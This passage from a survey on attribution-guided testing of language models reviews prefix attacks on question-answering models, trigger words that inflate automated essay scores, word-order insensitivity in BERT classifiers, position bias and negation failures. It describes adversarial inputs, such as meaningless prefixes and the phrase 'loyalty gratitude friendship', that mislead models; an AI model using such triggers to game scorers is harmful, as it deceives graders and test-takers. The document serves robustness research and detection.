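Some of the fall to 19% could have come from putting any unfamiliar phrase before the question, and from trying three prefixes, which gave the model three chances to fail. The controls, which test for both effects, lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The prefixes based on attributions lowered it by 42, so the attributions had identified unusually disruptive words, which someone trying harmless phrases at random would probably have missed. Length explains at most some of the gap, since "in not many words" and "answer this for me" both have four words and differ by 17 points. But six handwritten phrases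 are a small sample, and a stricter control would have used phrases from people who were trying to break the model without seeing its attributions.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh had already reported in 2016 that models of this kind often settle on an answer after processing only part of the question. Attribution confirmed this and led the researchers to a new failure, sensitivity to prefixes. It did not help with the most extreme cases, in which the model gave the same answer to an empty question as to the full one. Those cases can be found just by giving the model an empty question. The researchers left them out of the attribution analysis because integrated gradients are not informative when the input and the baseline lead to the same prediction.

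### Questions about tables

The table model, Neural Programmer, converted each question into a short program of four operations and ran it on the table. It got 33.5% of the validation questions right. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?" it gave the correct answer, but its program used the operation "first", which picks the top row, instead of finding the largest number. Attribution showed that the word "gold" triggered this choice. The answer was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. Accuracy fell to 23% on a version of the data with tables altered in ways that included reordering the rows.

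Here the researchers could attribute each operation separately, which gave them a list of trigger words. For example, "not" tended to trigger the operations "next", "last" and "min", and "same" triggered "next". They put these words into empty phrases and added them before or after the question. Two phrases, "in not a lot of words" and "if its all the same", together reduced accuracy to 5.6%, and adding two more reduced it to 3.3%. Two control phrases, "please answer" and "do you know", reduced it only to 27.1%. It is fairer to compare this with 5.6% than with 3.3%, because both results used two phrases and each extra phrase gives the model another chance to fail.

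Some of the other faults could easily come up in practice, though few users would type "if its all the same" into a search box. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" triggered an operation that the program needed, and deleting it led to a wrong answer. Removing such minor words from all the questions lowered accuracy to 28.5%. People often leave such words out of searches and would type "top ethnicity" instead.

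When given an empty question, the model still produced a program, and on average 36.9% of the operations it chose for real questions matched this default program. Attributing the defaults to column names showed that "rank", "gold" and "nation" led the model to skip the last row. Medal tables often end with a row of totals, so the model had probably learned to exclude that row, and it would wrongly drop the last country from a table without one. This is probably the study's clearest case of detection, since a tester would be unlikely to think of this flaw without the attributions. But Mudrakarta and colleagues did not measure how many errors the flaw caused.

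### Questions about passages

The third model's failure was already known. In 2017, Jia and Liang had shown that an extra sentence could mislead reading-comprehension models if it resembled an answer, even though it did not change the correct one. Mudrakarta and colleagues used attribution to investigate why some of these sentences misled the model and others did not.

One question asked where Victoria ranks in Australia by gross state product. Adding a sentence about Adelaide's rank in New Zealand to the passage did not fool the model. The word "Australia" had a high attribution, and a version of the sentence that kept this word and came at the start of the passage did fool the model. Of 1,000 such attacks, 508 succeeded. Attacks failed 63% of the time when the added sentence lacked a noun or adjective with a high attribution, and 40% of the time when it had one.

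This is weaker evidence for the attributions than the prefixes are. A sentence may mislead the model more when it shares more words with the question, whichever words those are, and the researchers did not test sentences that lacked only low-attribution words for comparison. In the Victoria example they also moved the sentence, which alone could have made a difference.

### What the method needed from people

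Mudrakarta and colleagues had to judge for themselves that "symmetrical" should matter and "in" should not. They state as a premise that most people are experts at answering questions and so can pick out the important words, even if they could never check whether a huge dataset is representative.

The premise is reasonable for short factual questions but may be less so for the instructions people give to generative models. *Which Words Matter Most in Zero-Shot Prompts?* (2025) measured the importance of individual words in such instructions by altering them, and found that proprietary and open models differed significantly in how closely the results matched human intuition. The premise is even harder to apply to an essay, because a good essay does not depend on any particular word.

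### Essay scoring

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, applied integrated gradients to three essay-scoring models, one based on BERT. They trained the models on school essays answering eight exam prompts. They used an empty essay as the baseline, so each word's attribution was its share of the score.

To test overstability, researchers deleted the words with the lowest attributions. The BERT model kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human scores after a quarter of the words were removed. Another model's scores changed by less than 1% when 40% of the words were removed, whereas an earlier study that deleted a similar share saw a 20% fall. Attribution therefore seems to have identified words that had little effect on the scores. Shuffling the sentences also made little difference. Two expert raters judged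 samples of the altered essays and agreed that nearly all these changes should have lowered the score.

The same models were also oversensitive, meaning a small change to an essay could greatly alter its score. When the researchers added "loyalty gratitude friendship" to the essays on one prompt, one model scored every essay higher, by an average of half the scale. Across the models and five of the prompts, three-word additions meant to raise scores did so for 41% to 100% of essays.

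A separate search, rather than attribution, found these trigger words by repeatedly swapping words to push the score in the desired direction. Attribution then helped explain the effect, since the trigger words received about three times as much attribution as ordinary words. Singla and colleagues used this difference to build a detector that judged from the sequence of attributions alone whether an essay contained triggers. It averaged 94.3% accuracy on triggers absent from its training data. On one prompt it reached 99%, against 60% for a detector that used BERT's internal states.

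The researchers also asked 20 test-takers and three experts to try to fool a testing company's system. The attribution detector and a second detector for improbable language together caught about 92% of most kinds of attack, including nonsense and repeated trigger words. They caught only about half of the attempts that used bad grammar or repeated parts of the question, which honest test-takers also do.

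### Attempts on generative models

Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the 2018 workflow on a large generative question-answering model. Chen and Besenk (2026) came closest in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, where they tested small models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, news articles and software issues. One was a generative version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. They used occlusion to find the most influential word in a text, had a language model remove or weaken that word, and discarded rewrites that failed automatic checks of meaning and fluency. They counted a changed label as a failure. As a control, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen words.

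On average, 4.63% of the rewrites caused a failure when the word was chosen by occlusion, and 3.91% when it was chosen at random. For the generative model, the figures were 14.42% and 12.08% on news, 5.89% and 4.93% on software issues, and 1.81% and 1.36% on reviews. Occlusion's advantage was consistent but small. The method of rewriting mattered more, as 4.27% of the language model's rewrites caused a failure, compared with 1.48% of plain deletions. These numbers are not directly comparable with those from 2018, because edits that preserve meaning give a tester much less freedom than an arbitrary prefix.

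The failures showed that the models relied on shortcuts. Deleting "(AFP)", the name of a news agency, from a headline about European stocks changed the headline's predicted category, and removing the word "bug" often made one model misclassify software issues. Chen and Besenk leave question answering and larger generative models to future work.

Other researchers have used parts of the workflow. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (2025) uses a small model's attributions to choose which words to alter when testing a large one. Tan and colleagues start from errors that benchmarks have already exposed. Reusing the 2018 method unchanged might not work well. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that integrated gradients perform poorly for large language models, because part of the line from the baseline to the input passes through embeddings unlike those of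 real text.

Testing models with the question removed is easier to repeat. In *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026) removed the questions from a Polish test about images. On multiple-choice items, GPT-5.4 fell only from 62.5% to 47.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 61.3% to 53.0%. Guessing cannot explain these scores, because a model had to choose the right option in every rotation of the list. But both models fell to around chance on yes/no questions and to zero on open-ended ones. The models could often infer the answer from the image and the options, but this doesn't mean that they ignore a question when they have one.

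According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), current models that answer questions about images neglect the image more often than the question, while models that control actions tend to neglect the instruction. Some models from around 2018 already ignored the image and guessed the answer from the question alone.

Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*, used Shapley values to measure this neglect in nine open generative models. They defined the value of a set *S* of text and image pieces as

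*v*(*S*) = KL(*p*<sub>text</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>∅</sub>) − KL(*p*<sub>text</sub> ‖ *p*<sub>S</sub>)

*p*<sub>text</sub> gives the probabilities of the possible answers without the image, *p*<sub>S</sub> gives them when the model receives only the pieces in *S*, and *p*<sub>∅</sub> gives them when it receives none of the pieces. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A piece with a positive Shapley value therefore moves the model towards the answer it would give without the image. The researchers combined these values into one bias score per question.

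On images that contradict common sense, such as bananas that aren't yellow, accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest bias scores and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The score was much less useful on ordinary images, where it predicted one model's errors only moderately better than chance.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues then used the score to search for prefixes that would help the model, the opposite of the 2018 attack. The search corrected 30.2% of the 374 answers that Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong, against 1.9% for a fixed neutral prefix. The best prefixes were short instructions to look at the image. But the questions were true-or-false, so any prefix that changed a wrong answer corrected it, and the search tried many prefixes while the baseline used only one. A fairer control would be to search the same number of prefixes without using the bias score.

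## Classifiers that ignored word order

BERT-type classifiers often kept their answers when the input's words were put in random order, much as the question-answering models of 2018 kept many of theirs after most of a question's words were removed. *Out of Order* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of word order on GLUE, a collection of language tasks on which 14 systems had by then scored above humans. At least eight of those systems were based on BERT, so the study describes the best classifiers of its time, though not today's models.

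### What shuffling showed

The researchers retrained BERT and two of its successors, RoBERTa and ALBERT, on each task. They kept only the test examples that a classifier had labelled correctly, balanced the two labels, and shuffled the words of one sentence in each example. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and guessing would give 50%. They defined word-order sensitivity as

*s* = (100 − *p*) / (100 − *b*)

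where *p* is the accuracy after shuffling and *b* is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means that shuffling changed no correct answer, and 1 means that it reduced the classifier to chance. When the task was to judge whether a passage answers a question, accuracy after shuffling was 89.42%, so *s* = (100 − 89.42) / (100 − 50) = 0.21.

| Task (GLUE name) | Accuracy after shuffling | Sensitivity | Accuracy after swapping two nouns |
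|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.69% | 0.99 | 71.75% |
| Does the passage imply the sentence? (RTE) | 75.69% | 0.49 | 85.86% |
| Are the two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.19% | 0.34 | 86.90% |
| Are the two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.89% | 0.32 | 96.51% |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.04% | 0.32 | 97.78% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.42% | 0.21 | 94.31% |

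On every task except grammar, the classifiers kept between 75% and 90% of their correct answers after the words were shuffled. Not all of these unchanged answers are failures. Lu and Datta (2022), in *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models*, point out that most people would still call "film the good very is" positive. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, found that predictions changed less when word order added less information to the words themselves. Pham and colleagues expected a system that understands language to either reject a shuffled sentence or guess. That standard seems too strict for film reviews.

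The classifiers' failure to notice noun swaps is harder to excuse, because a swap leaves a grammatical sentence that often means something else. One swap produced the question "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", and a classifier remained 99% confident that a passage about Phillips managing Apollo answered it. Classifiers also often labelled a real question and a shuffled version of it as duplicates.

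### What LIME added

Pham and colleagues then compared RoBERTa's attributions before and after shuffling on 100 examples per task. They used LIME, which estimates each word's importance by blanking random sets of words. The average size of a word's score, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell by 0.036 for grammar and 0.019 for RTE, but changed by only about 0.008 for the other four tasks. They concluded that in those four tasks a word contributed almost the same amount regardless of the words around it.

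That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The researchers chose the 100 examples only from those the classifier labelled correctly in all five random shuffles, which left out cases where order mattered. An average can also stay the same while importance moves from one word to another.

Shuffling detected this failure, and attribution then confirmed it and partly explained it. On an ordinary review, LIME might highlight "thrilling", which would not look suspicious. The attributions did show what the sentiment classifier relied on. When a sentiment dictionary listed the most important word as positive, the review was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94.4% of the time. Pham and colleagues infer that a single word could predict at least 60% of the labels. However, someone who didn't already know the classifier's prediction might do worse,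 because LIME had picked the word that best supported that prediction, and every prediction in the sample was correct.

Changing the network itself gave a better explanation. In the QNLI classifier, the researchers found that 15 of the 144 attention heads (units that each perform one attention operation) matched similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their order. Disabling these heads reduced accuracy from 100% to 75.5%, while disabling 15 random heads reduced it only to 97%. The classifier was largely comparing words, a shortcut that works when passages that answer a question tend to repeat its words.

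To make RoBERTa more sensitive to word order, the researchers trained it to distinguish real sentences from copies with two words swapped before training it on a task. This raised word-order sensitivity by a factor of about 1.5 to 2 on the five tasks other than grammar. Average accuracy on normal text rose by about one percentage point on RTE and by half a point or less on three other tasks, and fell slightly on film reviews. Developers who relied on benchmark accuracy therefore had little reason to fix the problem.

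### Why one score per word cannot show order

Suppose two classifiers detect headlines about dog attacks. One outputs 1 if "dog", "bites" and "man" appear in that order, the other outputs 1 if they appear in any order, and both otherwise output 0. Both output 1 for "dog bites man" and 0 if a developer blanks any of the words.

The two classifiers agree on all eight versions of the headline that blanking can produce. Occlusion gives every word a score of 1 for both classifiers, and Shapley values give every word 1/3. LIME must also score the two classifiers identically if it uses the same versions. Yet for "man bites dog" the order-sensitive classifier outputs 0 and the other still outputs 1. Blanking never tests another order because it leaves each remaining word in its place. Gradient methods might give the two classifiers different scores, since they use more than these eight outputs, but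 a single number per word still would not show that the difference came from word order.

Lu and Datta demonstrated this with three networks trained on strings of eight symbols. One learned to detect a repeated symbol at the start of the string, another a repeated symbol in adjacent positions, and the third a repeated symbol anywhere. For strings such as 11234567, ordinary Shapley values were identical for all three networks and split the credit equally between the first two symbols.

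### Scores for pairs and for positions

One remedy is to score pairs of words as well as single words. The simplest interaction score for two words is

*I* = *F*(both) − *F*(first alone) − *F*(second alone) + *F*(neither)

The interaction score is −1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = −2 for the toy sentiment model that handles "not good" correctly, and −1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the model that treats "not" as a complaint and ignores "good". The score therefore distinguishes two models that have the same Shapley values.

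*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applies integrated gradients twice to measure how much one word contributes to another word's attribution. Of two classifiers tested on "this movie was not bad", the one that correctly called it positive had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the one that called it negative had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". The number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the length of the text, but *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended interaction scores from about 20 inputs to about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter.

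Interaction scores computed from the same eight blanked versions still don't distinguish the two dog-attack classifiers. They can show that "dog", "bites" and "man" had a joint effect, but testing whether their order mattered requires reordering the words.

A developer could compare attributions before and after reordering the words, as Pham and colleagues did with LIME. For "man bites dog", the Shapley values are all 0 for the order-sensitive classifier and still 1/3 each for the one that ignores order. This distinguishes the two classifiers, but so do their outputs, 0 and 1 respectively, so the attributions add little.

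Lu and Datta instead made order part of the attribution. In their order-sensitive Shapley values, a sentence of *n* words has 2*n* players, one for each word and one for each word's position. Removing a word blanks it, and removing a position lets that word swap places at random with other words whose positions are also removed. For the order-sensitive classifier, each word in "dog bites man" gets about 0.29 and each position about 0.04, and the six values add up to 1. For the classifier that ignores order, each word gets 1/3 and each position gets 0.

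Transformers have a separate representation of position, so one could also try attributing predictions to it directly. Lu and Datta did this with integrated gradients on their symbol tasks, but the results had a correlation of at most 0.12 with the correct attributions, compared with 0.96 for their best method. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and Chefer (2025) found that earlier versions of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers had left out position. They added rules for it and report more faithful explanations for models including LLaMA 3.

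The order scores also helped to find a new failure. The HANS test contains pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyers" and "The lawyers visited the doctors", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A BERT classifier got 58% of HANS right, and retraining it with extra examples of inverted sentences raised this to 67%. The classifier had apparently learned to treat shared words as weaker evidence of an implication, without relying more on their order. On pairs without an implication, the total score for words fell from 1.01 to 0.36, while the total for positions hardly moved, from −0.60 to −0.58, where a negative score counts against an implication.

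Lu and Datta reasoned that such a classifier might wrongly reject a pair of identical sentences, so they tested it on such pairs. It scored 64%, while the original classifier scored 100%. A classifier retrained on examples that a word-counting model could not learn reached 72% on HANS and still scored 94% on identical pairs. Ordinary Shapley values had shown no difference between the two retrained classifiers on the inverted sentences. Attribution detected a failure here, but only after the researchers had built a method to look for the fault they suspected.

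### Models that use order when they need it

Shuffling the words reduced BERT-type classifiers to chance on Pham and colleagues' grammar task, which shows that these classifiers can use word order. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, argue that order looks unimportant in most test sentences because the words alone already convey the meaning. For example, "chef", "chopped" and "onion" can be understood in any order because chefs chop onions.

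Researchers trained probes to tell subjects from objects using BERT's internal states, then tested them on sentences with the two swapped, such as "The onion chopped the chef". In the later layers, the probes identified the roles correctly in both versions. In the early layers, they mostly assigned each noun its usual role. When the researchers shuffled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, the probes did little better than chance on nouns in unusual roles, so a word's rough position was not enough to identify its role. These results show that BERT represents grammatical roles, but a classifier retrained on GLUE may not use that information.

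BERT's original task, filling in missing words, depends heavily on word order, both in English and in other languages. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (Feldman, Barak and Peng, 2026) tested two multilingual models of this type in English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian. Shuffling whole sentences reduced accuracy by 91% to 98% relative to normal text. One model's accuracy in English fell from 30.3% to 0.6%. The drop was large even in Russian, which marks many grammatical roles with word endings. Part of the drop may have occurred because shuffled text doesn't resemble real sentences, rather than because the information carried by word order was lost.

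In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by training small generative models from scratch on reordered versions of ten European languages. The more irregular the order, the worse the models predicted the next token, but reversing every sentence made little difference. Languages with free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were as a group no more robust to reordering than languages with fixed order. Differences in vocabulary explained the variation between languages better. Transformers evidently learn from regular word order, even when it is unnatural, so the insensitivity to word order on GLUE probably comes more from the tasks than from the architecture.

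### Order in generative models

Recent work on generative models concerns two opposite faults. A model may ignore order and give the same answer when a new order should change it, or it may be too sensitive to order and change its answer when the new order should make no difference, for instance when someone rearranges the options in a multiple-choice question. The same model can have both faults, and passing a test for one does not show whether it has the other.

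Evidence on whether models ignore word order is mixed. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that who did what to whom had only a weak influence on how four language models represented sentences, although some attention heads captured it reliably. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly different models represent the same sentences. Similarity fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when one model was given a shuffled version, but only to 0.44 when it was given a paraphrase. Shuffling hardly mattered in the first layer, which fits the pattern in BERT.

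Reasoning models can perform well even when the words they read are shuffled. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) gave models written reasoning for problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and asked for the answer. They scored between 62% and 90% when the words were shuffled, but at most 2.67% when random words replaced them. This is not necessarily a failure, because a model may be able to find the answer among the shuffled words without following the argument.

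Errors caused by changes in order are better documented. *The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) reports that when GPT-4o mini had to choose which of two answers people would prefer, changing their order lowered its F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.56 to 0.51. GPT-4o's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU stayed at 0.83. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling the statements in logic puzzles improved GPT-4o's results and worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom, so it did better with some orders.

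Accuracy in newer and larger models depends less on where the correct answer appears. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct MMLU answer at A for every question, then at B, C and D, and measured the gap between the best and worst accuracy. With five solved examples in the prompt, the gap was 56.9 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 2.2 for GPT-5.2. Asking Qwen3-1.7B to think step by step, without examples, reduced its gap to 5.1 points. With the same instruction, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 3.6 points in English but 20.8 in Chinese, so testing only in English can miss the problem. DeepSeek models that reason at length before answering had almost no gap.

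A small gap can still hide unstable answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often in every position, the overall preference for certain letters is the product of two quantities:

spread of letter choices = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the model's choice changes with the order of the options, and the skew measures how strongly its choices on those questions favour particular letters. A model that flips on 30% of questions but favours no letter has a skew of zero. Rotating the options and counting the flips detects sensitivity to order without attribution, and works on a closed model.

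## Negation in open-weight language models

Adding "not" to a sentence changes it less than shuffling its words does, but should change a model's answer far more often. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trace the debate over negation to Kassner and Schütze, who argued in 2020 that BERT-type models did not learn negation well enough from unlabelled text. Such a model might complete both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that some of these models did respond to negation when given enough context. In datasets for judging whether one sentence implies another, negation words partly predicted the label, so a classifier could rely heavily on "not" without working out what it negated.

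The first generative models did no better. In 2023 Truong, Baldwin, Verspoor and Cohn tested GPT-Neo, GPT-3 and InstructGPT on six negation benchmarks. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026), the models often ignored negation, missed the meaning of negative words and failed to reason with them. Larger models were no better and sometimes worse, unless they had also been trained to follow instructions.

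### How current models do

Results for the models of 2026 depend heavily on the question. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks. This gave 105,048 pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", and they used half of them for the final test. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%. Among six open-weight models, the figure ranged from 37% for Gemma 3-27B to 71% for Llama 3.1-8B.

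Some of the repeated answers may not be real failures, because the questions are odd. Someone who reads "What is not the capital of Spain?" could well suspect a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but not that anybody would ask them. Another of their findings is harder to explain this way. Models tended to have a favourite answer to negated questions of a given kind, and they repeated an answer they should have avoided more often when it was also their favourite. For example, a model that says "Paris" whenever it is asked for a city that is not a country's capital will be wrong only when the country is France.

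Claude Sonnet 5 did far better on a task that looks much harder. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) gave models sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true", told them how to interpret "not", and asked whether a conclusion followed. The interpretation matters when rules form a loop. If *e* holds whenever *f* does not, and *f* holds whenever *e* does not, the rules have two consistent solutions, one with *e* and one with *f*. *e* is then accepted if a conclusion has to be true in only one solution, but rejected if it has to be true in all of them.

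Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol made no mistakes on 120 sets of rules under four interpretations of "not". OpenAI's o4-mini got 94.8% right, and most of its errors came under an interpretation that allows a statement to be undefined. Three open-weight models, Qwen2.5-coder 32B, DeepSeek-R1 32B and Llama3-8B, scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the interpretation. So a frontier model can apply "not" correctly through a long chain of rules when the prompt defines the word. Its repeated answers to short questions probably have more to do with how it reads the question than with being unable to handle negation.

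Models' accuracy also depends on how a question expresses negation. Hasan and colleagues wrote 14,320 yes-or-no questions about inferences with words like "probably" and "must", and tested 29 mostly open-weight models. Switching between "incorrect" and "not correct" changed accuracy by as much as 64 percentage points. The two are logically equivalent, but the researchers acknowledge that "Is it not correct that...?" invites a yes in conversation. The main measure was the lower of a model's accuracy on questions whose answer is yes and its accuracy on those whose answer is no, and only nine models beat chance on it. However, most models favoured one of the two answers even without negation, so this result is only weak evidence that they mishandle negation.

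In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested negation in moral judgements by asking 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas. In one, a man cannot afford surgery for his daughter, and the proposal was either that he should rob a store or that he should not. Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as an endorsement of the action. By this count, four small open-weight models endorsed the actions 24% of the time for proposals with "should" and 77% of the time for proposals with "should not".

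The models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time. They mostly disagreed whatever the proposal was, as though "not" were missing, so the 77% does not mean that they were recommending what the prompt had forbidden. When people read a sample of 198 responses from all the models, they found that 39 of the 102 responses counted as endorsements were not genuine endorsements. The small models also had to state a decision before giving any reasons, and in nearly a third of their sampled responses the reasons contradicted the decision.

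Larger commercial models were steadier on average. Endorsement rose from 25% to 34% for eight American models and fell from 37% to 21% for four Chinese ones. Across the study's four wordings, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed least, while Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than one of the small open-weight models. The version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering was less than half as unstable as the version that doesn't. Elkins and Chun did not test whether models obey prohibitions in their instructions, so the figures don't show how often a model would do what an operator had forbidden.

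### A correct signal that later layers override

To find out why models fail on negation, Zhou and colleagues looked inside six open-weight models with about seven billion parameters each. These were base models, which had learned to predict text but had no further training as assistants. The researchers wrote 81 factual questions, had GPT-4 help produce another 81, and put each into four sentence patterns, which gave 648 minimal pairs. One pair is

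- "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a"
- "An animal that is not an amphibian is a"

with "frog" as the right answer to the first and "dog" as the right answer to the second. A model is correct if the right answer has a higher logit than the other one.

| Model | Accuracy without negation | Accuracy with negation | Sensitivity to negation | Accuracy with negation after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
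| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

The models were nearly always right without negation and right only about half the time with it. Yet they did respond to "not", as the sensitivity column shows. Write the gap between the two logits as

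Δ = ℓ(dog) − ℓ(frog)

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which Δ is larger for the prompt with "not" than for the prompt with "indeed". If Δ is −5 with "indeed" and −1 with "not", the pair counts as sensitive because "not" shifts Δ by 4 towards "dog". The model's answer is still wrong, because "frog" has the higher logit.

Sensitivity is a lenient measure because it counts a tiny shift in the right direction as much as a large one. But the shifts were not just noise, because on average they were larger than the shifts between randomly chosen pairs of answer words in all 500 trials for each model. Accuracy is a little strict, since it depends on one particular right answer. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the logits of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy with negation rose to between 53% and 64%, still far below accuracy without negation.

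Zhou and colleagues tested whether an accuracy near 50% meant that the models were guessing. They used OLMo-2, whose developers have released copies from different stages of its training. Its accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply early in training, then partly recovered and levelled off. Guessing would not produce such a drop. The pattern suggests that the model first learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" regardless of the words in between, and later only partly learned to correct for "not".

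The researchers suspected that attention in the later layers was strengthening this association. They tested this by ablation, which means switching off part of a model and observing the effect. From a chosen layer onwards, they let the last token of the prompt attend only to itself and to the first token, a marker without content. This stops the last token from collecting any more information from the prompt. The rest of the model still runs fairly normally, because heads seem to attend to the first token by default when they have nothing to contribute, and the last token already gave these two positions between 64% and 80% of its attention.

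Zhou and colleagues tried every starting layer. Layer 17 of 32 worked best for Llama-3.1, raising accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. For Mistral, the best was layer 18 of 32, which raised it from 45.2% to 65.9%. All six models improved. Accuracy on prompts without negation fell only slightly, because it had almost reached its normal level by that point. So the later attention layers were raising the score for "frog" in prompts where an earlier part of the model had already lowered it relative to "dog".

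The gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers picked the best layer using the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. Even with this bias, the ablation removed only about 35% of Llama's errors and 38% of Mistral's. Late attention is a cause of these failures, but in most cases something else was also wrong, or the correct signal was too weak to produce the right answer even after the ablation.

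In Llama, switching off attention in a few layers around layer 14 sharply reduced accuracy on negated prompts, while doing the same around layer 17 improved it. Switching off attention in much later layers made little difference. The layers that help with negation are therefore close to those that interfere with it, so a developer could not fix the model simply by cutting off its second half.

### Building "not Y" or suppressing "Y"

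A model might get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in two ways. It could promote animals in general and then push down frogs and newts, which Zhou and colleagues call suppression. Or it could first build a representation of "not an amphibian" as a whole, which then promotes animals such as mammals. They call this construction. Earlier work on attention heads mostly found suppression.

The first step is the same in both cases. By layer 4, the researchers could tell almost perfectly from the model's internal state at "amphibian" whether "not" had come before it, so early attention had moved that information there. Attention in the middle layers then carries information from "amphibian" to the last token. To identify that information, the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output table as if it came from the final layer and lists the tokens with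 the highest and lowest logits.

The middle layers of Llama seem to construct the meaning of a negated phrase by promoting alternatives to what is negated. They promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for a place not near the ocean. There were also signs that the model suppresses the negated concept, since the tokens with the lowest logits included "Europeans" and "europe" when the prompt negated "Europe".

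A second language model then checked the lists for all the prompts. For over 80% of the prompts, it found a word related to "not Y" among the ten highest tokens in at least one of nine layers. For over 30%, it found a word related to "Y" among the lowest tokens. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models both construct "not Y" and suppress "Y", and that construction plays the larger part.

The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker than it looks. Ten tokens in each of nine layers give up to 90 chances of a match, and the instructions accepted any property incompatible with "Y". Far more words are incompatible with "gas" than are closely related to it, so accidental matches should be more common for construction. Running the same count on prompts without "not" would have measured this difference. But both counts peaked at layer 14, where ablation did the most damage, and accidental matches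 would not be expected to peak there.

Zhou and colleagues next took the difference between the two answers' logits, as in contrastive attribution, and measured how much more each later component contributed to it with "not" than without. They then scored the sparse-autoencoder features within the most important components. In a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one such feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". Only eight of the roughly 20 prompts they examined by hand had a promoting feature they could interpret, and in some of the others the entire effect was attributed to the autoencoder's errors.

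Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression more. In Gemma 3-12B, attention heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" by attending to "Spain" attended less to "Spain" when the question contained "not". Other heads kept the information that the answer should be a city, and a group of neurons promoted a favoured alternative such as "Paris". One head gave 36% of its attention to the answer-bearing words in ordinary questions and 9% in negated questions that the model got right. When the model repeated its original answer to the negated question, the drop was smaller, from 38% to 17%.

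Yoon and colleagues conclude that negation fails because the correction is too weak, whereas Zhou and colleagues blame a competing shortcut. We can't distinguish these explanations from the final logits, since a weak correction and a strong shortcut give the same result. The two studies also used different prompts, and Yoon and colleagues worked with models trained as assistants. The explanations suggest different repairs. Yoon and colleagues retrained Gemma 3-12B to shift its logits further when it was more confident in the original answer. The share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58% to 97% on the benchmark used for training and from 47% to 85% on five others, with almost no loss on general tests.

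Either explanation might hold for some kinds of prompts but not others. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traced negation in GPT-2 Small to a few attention heads. Switching them off made the model less sensitive to negation on the study's main prompts but more sensitive on a second dataset.

### What a score on "not" can tell a developer

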